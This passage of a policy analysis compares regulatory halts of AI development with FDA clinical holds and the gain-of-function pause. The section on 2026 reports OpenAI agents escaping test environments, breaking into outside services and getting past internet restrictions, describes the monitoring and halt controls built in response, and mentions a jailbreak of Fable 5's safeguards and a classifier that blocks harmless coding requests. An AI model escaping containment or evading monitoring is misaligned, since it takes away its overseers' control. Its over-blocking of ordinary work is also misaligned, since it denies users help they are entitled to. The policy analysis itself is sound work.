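Meta kept working on Llama during the pause. When xAI announced Grok-2 in August, it compared Grok-2 with a Llama 3 model that has 405 billion weights, and Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, while the pause was still in force. Meta's engineers had lost one source of data but could still train on the rest of their data.

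Regulators took about six of the eleven months to work out what the law required. The Irish regulator waited until September 4 to ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, for a formal opinion. The Board issued it in December. Meta submitted revised plans in February, made further changes and began training on May 27, 2025.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists those changes, which include clearer notices, an easier form for objecting, a longer notice period, and filters on both the training data and the model's answers. These were modest changes for a company of Meta's size. If the authorities had agreed on their requirements before asking Meta to stop, the pause could probably have been much shorter.

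Nobody settled whether Meta's training was lawful. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta welcomed the Board's opinion, which it said "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". Ireland's Data Protection Commission described the same opinion as setting out general criteria, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the regulator has neither approved Meta's training nor found it compliant.

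On May 23, 2025, a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an injunction against Meta's AI training, taking the provisional view that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests and did not need consent, according to Digital Policy Alert. Hamburg's privacy commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, had begun a procedure that could have stopped the training in Germany for up to three months (Brandstätter, 2025, *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training*). He dropped it after the ruling. He still believes the training should stop and expects the European Court of Justice to decide, according to Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe’s highest court*. If that court agrees with him, regulators will have to decide what to do about models that Meta has already trained.

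### Brazil's order

On July 2, 2024, Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, suspended the part of Meta's new privacy policy that allowed training on personal data, including data about people who did not use Meta's products. BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil* quotes the ANPD's reason, an "imminent risk of serious and irreparable or difficult-to-repair damage" to people's fundamental rights. Meta called the decision a setback for innovation.

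The fine for disobeying was 50,000 reais (roughly $9,000) a day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Faces Suspension of AI Data Training in Brazil*. Over all 59 days, the fines would have totaled about $530,000, which a company of Meta's size could have treated as a small business expense. Meta must therefore have had other reasons to comply, such as the risk of heavier penalties later.

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On July 10 the authority upheld the suspension but gave the company more time to show that it had complied, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. The ANPD lifted the order on August 30, after approving a plan under which Meta would notify users, explain the training more precisely and tell people about their right to object. Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal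 data* (2024) reported that Meta started sending the notices on September 3.

Meta made similar changes in Brazil and Europe, but the European pause lasted almost six times as long. One likely reason is that Brazil's ANPD could approve a plan by itself, whereas the Irish regulator wanted agreement across Europe first. An order to a frontier developer could also last longer if several agencies had to agree on when work could resume.

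### Why regulators acted before release

*AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, 2024) gives the main reason for acting early, which is that training a large language model on personal data "cannot simply be reversed". Each post slightly changes a great many of the model's weights, and later training changes the same weights again. Engineers can delete the post from a database, but the model has no corresponding part that they can delete.

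A developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the data. Suppose Tarn is on day 60 of its 90-day run when it learns that it had no right to use a collection of posts. If it added the posts to the training only on day 40, it can return to that day's checkpoint and lose 20 days of work. If it mixed them in from the beginning, no clean checkpoint exists and it loses all 60 days. If a regulator had objected before the run, Tarn could have left the posts out and lost only the time needed to prepare other data.

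Researchers are also developing "machine unlearning", which adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of particular examples. It takes less computation than retraining, but it is hard to prove that none of that influence remains.

Regulators had an especially strong case for acting early against Meta because it planned to publish the model's weights. After that, no regulator could have ensured that every copy was retrained.

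An early halt can therefore save work, whereas Tarn would say that an order on day 60 wastes it. This depends on the regulator knowing what is wrong before training starts. A regulator can see from a privacy policy that a company plans to use people's posts, but it usually cannot tell from a training plan that a model will become dangerously good at hacking. It may have to wait until day 60 to find out.

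Early intervention will also teach other developers to say less if regulators mostly stop those who announce their plans. Meta consulted the regulator before training and then waited eleven months. X began training before the regulator intervened, and Grok-2 came out five days after X promised to stop using the posts. Fratta complained that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data and been less open about it. An unnamed lawyer at a large European AI company told Computer Weekly that American companies often go ahead in a legal grey area and "ask for forgiveness later".

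### From halts to conditions

Since 2024 the Irish regulator has tended to negotiate changes before training starts. In March 2025 LinkedIn told it of a plan to start training on European members' data in early November. The regulator raised concerns about transparency, sensitive data and users under 18. LinkedIn then reduced the amount of data and the period it covered, added filters, and strengthened its protection of minors. The regulator saw no need to intervene further, but it did not approve the training, and it required LinkedIn to submit a report within five months of starting.

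LinkedIn gave the regulator about eight months' notice before starting to train. Meta gave only about three months' notice in 2024, and European regulators had not yet agreed on what to require. A developer that leaves enough time for review may avoid an interruption.

The Irish regulator has investigated X further but has not imposed a new halt. In April 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to develop Grok, and it was still gathering information at the end of the year. In February 2026 it opened another inquiry, into sexualised images of real people, including children, apparently made with Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2026). A developer can continue its work during an inquiry, so X could train several versions of Grok before the regulator decides whether the first use of the data was lawful.

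### When the model already exists

The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, the one that the Irish regulator had requested, covers models that a developer has already trained unlawfully. It leaves each authority to choose a measure that is appropriate, necessary and proportionate in the particular case. The options it lists include:

- a fine;
- a temporary limit on the use of the data;
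- erasing the part of the dataset that the developer used unlawfully;
- if that is not possible, erasing the whole dataset, the model or both.

An authority judging whether a measure is proportionate may consider how the developer could fix the problem, such as by retraining the model. If Tarn could retrain Larch 1 without the unlawful posts, an order to delete the model would be harder to justify if it didn't give Tarn the chance to do so.

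The opinion also distinguishes models that still contain personal data from models that are anonymous. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the chance that anyone could extract a person's training data from it, or obtain the data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. If Tarn can show that Larch 1 meets this standard, the unlawful training should not by itself make later use of the model unlawful, although an authority can still punish the training. If Larch 1 contains personal data, the authority has to judge how far the original breach affects its later use. The Board also expects a company that buys Larch 1 from Tarn to check whether Tarn developed it lawfully.

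None of these measures forbids further versions. Tarn could lose Larch 1 and start Larch 2 the same day with data it had a right to use. The opinion may even give a developer a reason to train a further version, because retraining without the unlawful data is one way to remedy the violation.

### Deletion so that a breach does not pay

The US Federal Trade Commission has deliberately made a company destroy finished work. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, settled FTC allegations that it had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and every facial-recognition model it had developed with its users' pictures. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said this made the company forfeit the fruits of its deception.

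In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The settlement required them to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

In 2023, the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's facial-recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters and that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the models derived from them, and the FTC banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. In this case, deletion served more to stop the company from using an unreliable system again than to take away a profit.

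The company's loss is part of the purpose of a deletion order. Suppose Tarn could earn an extra $50 million by training on data it has no right to use, with a 5% chance of the regulator finding out. If the regulator would only make Tarn retrain the model, at a cost of $200 million, the expected penalty is $10 million and breaking the law is profitable. If Tarn would lose a model worth $2 billion, the expected penalty is $100 million, which is more than it would gain. Deletion also removes the advantage of training without permission and dealing with the regulator afterwards.

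This justification does not apply to a safety halt on a developer that has obeyed the law. Tarn would have no wrongful profit to give up, and the regulator would gain nothing by making the halt more expensive than necessary. The regulator should prefer an order that preserves the checkpoints, unless the stored weights are themselves dangerous.

The FTC's standard wording also covers anything partly derived from the unlawful data, so a deletion order might reach further versions by accident. If Tarn had trained Larch 2 on answers written by Larch 1, its lawyers would have to argue about whether Larch 2 was also partly developed with the unlawful data. Such an order could destroy more if developers used old models more often to build new ones.

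Everalbum itself may have lost little. By the time of the settlement, it had closed the app and renamed itself Paravision, and a newer facial-recognition model had already replaced the work that the FTC told it to destroy. The company said this model used none of the app users' data.

### How much the training halts cost

The three halts of 2024 appear to have wasted little engineering work. X said the dataset it deleted included a tiny fraction of its European users' posts. Meta had not yet started training on the European posts, so it had no partly trained model to abandon. It also honoured the objections it had received before the pause, so users did not have to resubmit them.

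Delay was the larger loss. In a statement written before the Cologne hearing and reported by Computer Weekly, Meta policy director Semjon Rens said that EU regulation had delayed the European roll-out of Meta's most advanced Llama model by six to 18 months and limited its capabilities. Rens had an interest in the matter, and his estimate covers EU regulation in general. Meta's own timetable also casts some doubt on how much the pause was to blame. In June 2024 Fratta wrote that without local data Meta could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience" and so could not launch its assistant. But Meta launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025, two months before it began training on Europeans' posts.

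Other companies may have benefited from Meta's wait. Fuchs said that if even Meta could rely on legitimate interests to train on personal data, many other companies probably could too. The legal question is not settled, but smaller developers now have criteria to follow and a court decision to cite.

These cases are still a poor guide to the losses from stopping Larch 2. Meta lost one source of data but could still use its chips and engineers to develop the next Llama. An order against Larch 2 would stop the whole project, and Tarn would have to find other work for the people and machines assigned to it. Meta and X had little of the idle time and decay that account for much of the loss in a full halt.

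The regulators also asked for things that developers knew how to provide. Meta, for example, could write a clearer notice or build a better objection form, and an official could check that it had. But if a regulator stopped Larch 2 because Tarn's agents kept escaping from their test environments, Tarn might not know how to fix the problem, and nobody could promise that it would find a fix in 59 days.

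## The 2026 halts at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI voluntarily halted parts of its development research three times to deal with a containment problem of this kind. A few weeks earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to restrict its two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew them from deployment for 19 days.

| Halt | When | What stopped | What went on | Condition for resuming |
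|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by government order | June 12 to July 1 | All customers' use of both models | Use of Anthropic's other models; work on safeguards | None announced |
| GPT-5.6, at the government's request | Late June to about July 9 | Full release | A limited release | None announced |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | From July; some jobs were still waiting on August 18 | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Other research | Each job had to meet new security rules |
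| OpenAI, reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced on August 18 | This training for the latest models meant for release | Smaller runs, evaluations, products | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, after the September incident | September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | ChatGPT and other products | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards |

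*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counts only two halts at OpenAI, one that began in July and one in September. In its own account, OpenAI separates the stop on risky jobs from the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, though the two probably overlapped.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block risky requests about hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on those safeguards in the month before the release.

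The government's directive arrived three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It barred foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company switched both off for all customers that day and left its other models available.

The directive explicitly included employees, so it also restricted internal use. On a plain reading, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could not use Fable 5 even to help repair it, while an American colleague could. Anthropic has not said whether this slowed the repair.

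The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Its letter gave no details of the danger, so Anthropic had to work out what to fix from a report that it believed had prompted the order. The company agreed that the method worked but argued that it was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic wrote that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one attack that the report demonstrated.

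Anthropic had an obvious interest in resuming sales, but outsiders can check its claim about rival models. The government has not published its evidence, and Perez notes that it has not published the directive or stated its legal basis either. If Anthropic was right, the suspension prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model.

The government may still have had good reason to act before it knew this. A method that gets minor help out of a model might also get dangerous help, and evaluators need time to find out. That would justify a suspension of a few days while they checked, with an explanation to the developer so it could start on a repair. A 19-day suspension that began with a letter containing no specifics is harder to justify.

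Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process, but it objected to the standard of evidence. It argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, so recalling models over one narrow weakness "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every developer.

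### How the suspension ended

Anthropic's engineers kept working while the models were off the market. They and the government trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

Continued development therefore ended this halt, so the case supports the objection that a ban on all further work can block the repair. But the work was narrow, and Anthropic could presumably have trained a separate classifier under an order that banned upgrades and new base models but allowed safeguards. The case supports exempting repairs but gives no reason to think Anthropic needed to build a successor to Fable 5.

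The classifier may not have been the only reason the government changed its mind. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Bove (2026) also reports two weeks of joint work. Government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the review may have mattered as much as the classifier. Lutnick's reference to approval also fits poorly with Executive Order 14,409, which had disclaimed any preclearance requirement that same month.

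Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because it went only to organisations the government had approved. A regulator that trusts some users more than others can gradually restore access to a dangerous model in this way. Perez points out that existing laws on stopping AI barely cover how a system should return to use.

The repair still inconveniences users because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it would reduce these errors over time but did not say how common they were.

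Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for judging ways around a model's safeguards. The scale would score:

- how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack the method helps with;
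- how much effort it takes to use;
- how easily someone else could find it.

A scale like this would have helped in June by letting the two sides argue about particular scores. Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first two criteria, by Anthropic's account. But the companies drafting the scale make or sell the models it would be used to grade, so a government should want its own evaluators to help set the thresholds.

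### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. Perez cites news reports that the company staggered the release in late June at the administration's request, because of concerns about hacking, and released the model more widely around July 9. The government's leverage came from voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor.

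No one has published a figure for what the delay cost. It probably disrupted customers less than a recall of the same length would have, since most had not yet started using the model. Even Anthropic's recall was mild compared with withdrawing a model that businesses had relied on for a year, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause its model training because its agents broke into Hugging Face and other outside services in July. In its August 18 post, OpenAI described a more limited pause, covering only research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, while other jobs waited for review.

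After finding on August 7 that Astra might be at the "Critical" level for hacking, OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to work on the model, and many jobs were still waiting to meet them when it published the post. It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. A regulator could likewise let safety projects resume before the rest. Tarn would then gain only a few weeks by misdescribing a project as safety work, much less than it could gain from a permanent exemption.

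The same post disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such work on its more capable models. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

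OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A permanent addition of that size can soon use more computing than a short stoppage wastes. Suppose Tarn has 10,000 chips running models that it now has to monitor, and needs another 2,000 chips for the monitoring. Leaving the original 10,000 idle for two weeks would waste 140,000 chip-days, which is as much as the monitoring uses in 70 days. A regulator estimating how much computing an order will take up should therefore count the conditions it sets for resuming as well as the halt itself.

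OpenAI's chips were not all idle. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources to safety. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying in the same interview that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded after further evaluations that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI was able to settle the question in 25 days partly because it had kept testing during the slowdown. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Astra was on sale by September 11.

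Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the safeguards delayed Astra without knowing when the company had originally planned to release it. A critic could say that the pause hardly slowed OpenAI, since a model with Critical hacking ability went on sale within five weeks of the first warning. OpenAI could answer that it used those weeks to build the safeguards the release required.

That August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios. Each company was judging its own models. The two companies may have reached different conclusions because the risks differed or only because their standards did, and outsiders had no common test to determine which.

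### OpenAI's September pause

On September 20, an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI made this public on September 25, hours after disclosing that other agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. It promised to resume the paused work "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again as AI developed.

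Unlike the earlier pauses, this one stopped testing as well as training. ChatGPT and the service other companies use to build on OpenAI's models were unaffected, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报).

The September incident offers some evidence that OpenAI had improved its monitoring more than its containment during the earlier pauses. In July, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents, according to Perez. In September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The September incident was smaller, so the comparison is loose, but wider monitoring probably helped. OpenAI had also spent weeks cutting risky jobs off from the internet, but an agent still reached it.

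OpenAI also decided to abandon the affected training run. 北京商报 reports that the company planned a new run with more measures to correct the model's behaviour, since the agent had escaped even though its training already penalised such escapes. This is the only one of the five halts after which a developer is known to have discarded training. OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted or what it cost.

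The halt probably did not cause that loss, since OpenAI could presumably have resumed the run in October but no longer wanted the model it would produce. If a regulator stopped Larch 2 because of a similar fault, Tarn might also have little reason to finish the run. The fault, rather than the regulator's order, would then have caused the wasted work that Tarn complained about.

During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which recommends that a developer prepare structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. This could be an important change, because OpenAI had previously stopped a run only after something went wrong. Under the guidelines,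 its staff would have to show in advance why a run should continue, though OpenAI would still judge that argument itself.

OpenAI resumed work on October 1. On October 23 it announced a simpler containment rule, under which frontier models could no longer use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and outside release. A job now stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, and a halt order cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*). These controls may make future halts less wasteful, because OpenAI can stop one dangerous job quickly instead of suspending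 a whole class of work while it investigates.

The US government did not ask for any of this. The day after OpenAI announced the September pause, Condon reported President Trump as saying that the country would not be "putting on brakes". His administration had forced a model off the market in June over a disputed weakness, but in September it let OpenAI decide what to do about a training run that had gone wrong.

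### The missing figures

Neither company has published what its halts cost in lost revenue, idle chips or staff time. In August, OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays" but gave no sum or number of days. In November, it said its pause in training and evaluation carried a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The 20% estimate for monitoring is the only published number that bears directly on cost.

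The companies have reasons to be vague about their losses. Both were preparing for expected stock-market listings, as Axios noted in August, and publishing a large loss could worry investors. OpenAI also wants rules that would bind its rivals, so it benefits from saying that stopping while they continue is expensive.

Indirect evidence suggests that the September pause left few chips idle. Siddiqui reports that earlier that month, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of chips for paying customers can use the ones it takes off training to serve them, although moving them may take longer than a short pause allows. OpenAI has not said whether it moved any chips this way.

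The decay would also have been small. At the rate of forgetting that Benkard measured at Lockheed, a team that stopped completely for 11 days would lose about 1.5% of its know-how. If the computing needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, it would fall only about 5% in those 11 days. Losses this small would be hard to notice in a company's records, so even complete accounts from OpenAI would be of little help in estimating the decay from a three-month stop.

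### Halts that the developer chose

OpenAI decided when to stop, which work to stop and when the danger had passed. A company with that freedom will tend to stop where it loses least. The largest run that OpenAI held back in August had not started, so no model was left half-trained. The same was true when Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks. If a regulator stopped Larch 2 on day 60 of 90, Tarn would have no choice about what to stop or when.

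The pauses were also limited enough in scope that OpenAI's engineers could spend them securing test environments and building monitoring, which the company badly needed anyway. An order that stopped all work on further versions might leave many of Tarn's engineers without comparable work, particularly once they had repaired the known faults.

These cases also cannot be used to separate the effect of compulsion from that of stopping development, because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw finished models, while OpenAI interrupted training voluntarily. Nobody ordered either company to stop training, so there is no example of how a frontier developer behaves under such an order, including whether it would cooperate with inspectors or move its research elsewhere.

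OpenAI's staff and investors also knew that the company could end each pause itself once it was satisfied with its safeguards. They had little reason to leave over an 11-day pause, whereas Tarn's engineers might well leave during an order with no end date.

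## Halts on drug trials and virus research

Nobody has yet ordered a frontier AI developer to stop training, but the US government orders drug companies to delay or suspend trials several hundred times a year. It has also twice stopped funding experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Both kinds of order take effect before there is a product to sell, so they show what happens to unfinished work when an official rather than the developer stops it.

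### How a clinical hold works

Before a company can test a new drug on people in the United States, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application describing the drug, the evidence so far and the trials it plans. If the FDA raises no objection within 30 days, the trials may begin. A clinical hold is an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way.

FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for putting a drug trial on hold. The agency can hold an early safety trial if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors running it lack the right training, if the company's briefing document for those doctors is misleading, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risk. It can also hold a later trial, which tests whether the drug works, if the design clearly cannot meet the trial's objectives.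 None of these grounds depends on how much the company has spent or how close the trial is to finishing.

The FDA can put a drug trial on hold because information is missing, without proving that the drug is dangerous. An AI regulator with the same power could put Tarn's next test of its agents on hold because Tarn couldn't explain how they had escaped from the last one.

FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2026), a manual for the staff who review vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products, describes the procedure:

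1. Staff raise the problem with the company and try to settle it. They may skip this step if patients face an immediate and serious risk, if they cannot reach the company, or if the company has already stopped the trial itself.
2. If the problem remains, a division director orders the hold. A full hold covers every trial under the application, while a partial hold covers one trial or part of one.
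3. Within 30 days, the FDA sends a letter that gives its reasons and the steps the company should take.
4. The company answers every point in the letter.
5. Within 30 days of a complete answer, the FDA tells the company whether the trial may proceed.

The FDA has found that discussion resolves most potential holds before it needs to issue an order. A new trial may start if the agency does not respond, but a company that has been ordered to stop may not restart until the agency gives permission. In 1997 Congress passed a law requiring the agency to reply to a company's answer to a hold within 30 days, according to the Federal Register (1998). The 30 days do not start until the answer is complete.

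A company can also appeal within the agency or go to court. Regenxbio, a gene-therapy company, sued in November 2019, complaining that the FDA had put its trials on hold without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*.

### How often trials stop, and for how long

In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold in the first 30 days. More than half of the 125 became active within a year. The most common problems were with how the company made the drug, then with the trial plan, and then with the animal safety tests. These figures exclude holds on trials already under way, which interrupt more work.

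Companies developing cell and gene therapies, which treat patients with living cells or new genetic material, face holds more often. Outsourced Pharma (2024) reports FDA figures showing that the agency held as many as 126 of 585 new applications (about 22%) between 2021 and 2023, each within 30 days.

Kweder and Hilscher (2024), in *Reducing The Number Of Clinical Holds On Cell And Gene Therapies*, cite an estimate that cell and gene therapies account for 40% of all clinical holds. That looks too high, because in data that Pink Sheet obtained from the FDA, they accounted for about 14% of holds in 2022 (70 of roughly 495), although the agency's two centres count their years differently. The higher figure may come from publicly announced holds. The FDA does not announce most holds itself, and a small company with a single product has more reason than a large company to tell its investors about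 a hold.

The best figures on duration also come only from holds that companies made public, in this case 33 on cell and gene therapies between 2020 and 2022. Kweder and Hilscher report that the FDA lifted about 80% of them, after 6.2 months on average. Holds over manufacturing problems averaged 8.4 months, and some holds lasted more than 19. The overall average leaves out holds that were still in force when the count ended, so the true figure is probably higher. It also includes up to two months for the FDA to write its letter and review the company's answer.

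A deadline for each of the regulator's replies does not limit how long a hold can last. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that some trials never come off hold even after three, four or five rounds of questions. A regulator that had 30 days to answer Tarn each time could likewise meet every deadline and still keep work on Larch 2 stopped for a year.

The FDA ran a pilot programme in 2023 and 2024 to reduce holds on gene-therapy trials. According to Inside Health Policy, a study by current and former officials concluded that the programme had succeeded, but those officials had a stake in the result.

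### What a hold keeps and what it costs

A clinical hold stops a company from giving the drug to people in the trials it covers. The company can still make the drug, test it on animals and analyse the results it already has, which it often needs to answer the FDA's letter. It can also change the drug or the trial, since the hold ends only when someone fixes the problem. An order forbidding further versions of an AI model would stop the developer from making comparable changes to the model.

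Partial holds preserve even more of the work. In fiscal year 2022, almost a third of the drug centre's 380 holds were partial. In December 2021, the FDA placed a partial hold on Lyfgenia, Bluebird Bio's gene therapy for sickle cell disease, after a patient under 18 developed persistent anaemia. The hold applied only to patients in that age group. The cause turned out to be a genetic condition the patient already had, and the FDA lifted the hold about a year later, after Bluebird agreed to screen for it. Kweder and Hilscher add that Bluebird won approval for all three of its gene therapies after holds.

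A trial is harder to resume than a training run, however. Tarn can reload a checkpoint and continue from the same point in the data. When the FDA suspends a trial, patients usually have to stop taking the drug, unless the agency lets them continue for their own safety. They can't make up the missed months of treatment later, so the gap may weaken the trial's results.

Delay can also end a project. BioWorld reports that in February 2024 the FDA stopped a trial of Rapt Therapeutics' eczema drug months before the main results were due. Rapt shut the programme down that November. Kweder and Hilscher warn that small companies may abandon a promising treatment because they run out of money during a long hold. They are consultants who help companies avoid holds, so they have an interest in stressing the harm, but the danger is real for a company with one product and little cash. Patients then lose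 the treatment for good, even if the company could, with more time, have resolved the FDA's concern.

Companies sometimes stop before the FDA tells them to. In 2026 Novartis paused eight trials of an experimental cell therapy after three patients died from an immune reaction, and Bristol Myers Squibb paused a rival programme as a precaution (Pinchbeck, 2026, *Industry Insights*). This resembles the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed for AI. Bristol Myers Squibb had its own reason to stop, because the same reaction might have killed its patients. Fell would have a similar reason if Tarn's agents had escaped through software that Fell also used, but not if the flaw were unique to Tarn.

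### The pause on gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists change an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. Virologists do this to learn which mutations might let a virus such as bird flu spread between people, so that they can watch for those mutations in nature and try to prevent a pandemic. However, an altered virus could escape from the laboratory and start a pandemic.

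Virus researchers first halted their work voluntarily. In January 2012, after two teams had made a deadly bird flu transmissible between ferrets, 39 scientists agreed to pause such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

The government's pause followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014. Staff shipped live anthrax that they believed was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild bird flu sample with a deadly strain. Epstein notes that none of these accidents involved engineering a virus that might cause a pandemic. But they showed that even the best laboratories made mistakes, and officials worried about the same mistakes with more dangerous material. If one of Tarn's agents escaped from a badly secured test, a regulator could reason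 the same way about Larch 2. Better security might remove the concern without a halt on training.

On October 17, 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. In the announcement, *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), the government promised to review the risks and benefits and produce a new policy in less than a year. The announcement came from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

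The scope was narrow, and researchers could still monitor natural viruses, study isolated genes and run computer models. An agency head could exempt a project that was urgently needed for public health or national security. According to HHS, contractors had to stop work already under way, while scientists with existing grants were asked to pause voluntarily.

NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. The Congressional Research Service compared those 18 with the 1,008 grants that NIH's infectious disease institute made in fiscal year 2013. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that the pause had stopped 21 proposed studies, ten of which NIH had eventually funded through exemptions.

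### What the pause cost researchers

Some of the delayed work was meant to protect people. The government virologist Kanta Subbarao told KPBS (2014) that scientists had no rodent in which they could study MERS, a recently emerged virus, and that the pause interrupted attempts to develop a small-animal model. The pause allowed exemptions for such work, but a scientist still had to persuade the funding agency's head that it was urgent. A similar objection to halting AI development is that the next model may fix the current one's faults.

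Other researchers did useful work within the limits. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the 2012 bird flu studies, continued to look for important mutations in a system without live virus. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that he planned to test those mutations in viruses when the pause ended. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier hoped to resubmit bird flu proposals that the US had approved and then put on hold.

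Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, described colleagues who were unsure when they could resume their research and spent much of their time justifying it. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, argued that experiments like the stalled ones had "done almost nothing" to improve preparation for a pandemic. If he was right, the public lost little from the delay. Collins and other supporters thought such experiments helped scientists develop countermeasures. Nobody can say what the stalled experiments would have discovered, so neither side could use them to settle the question.

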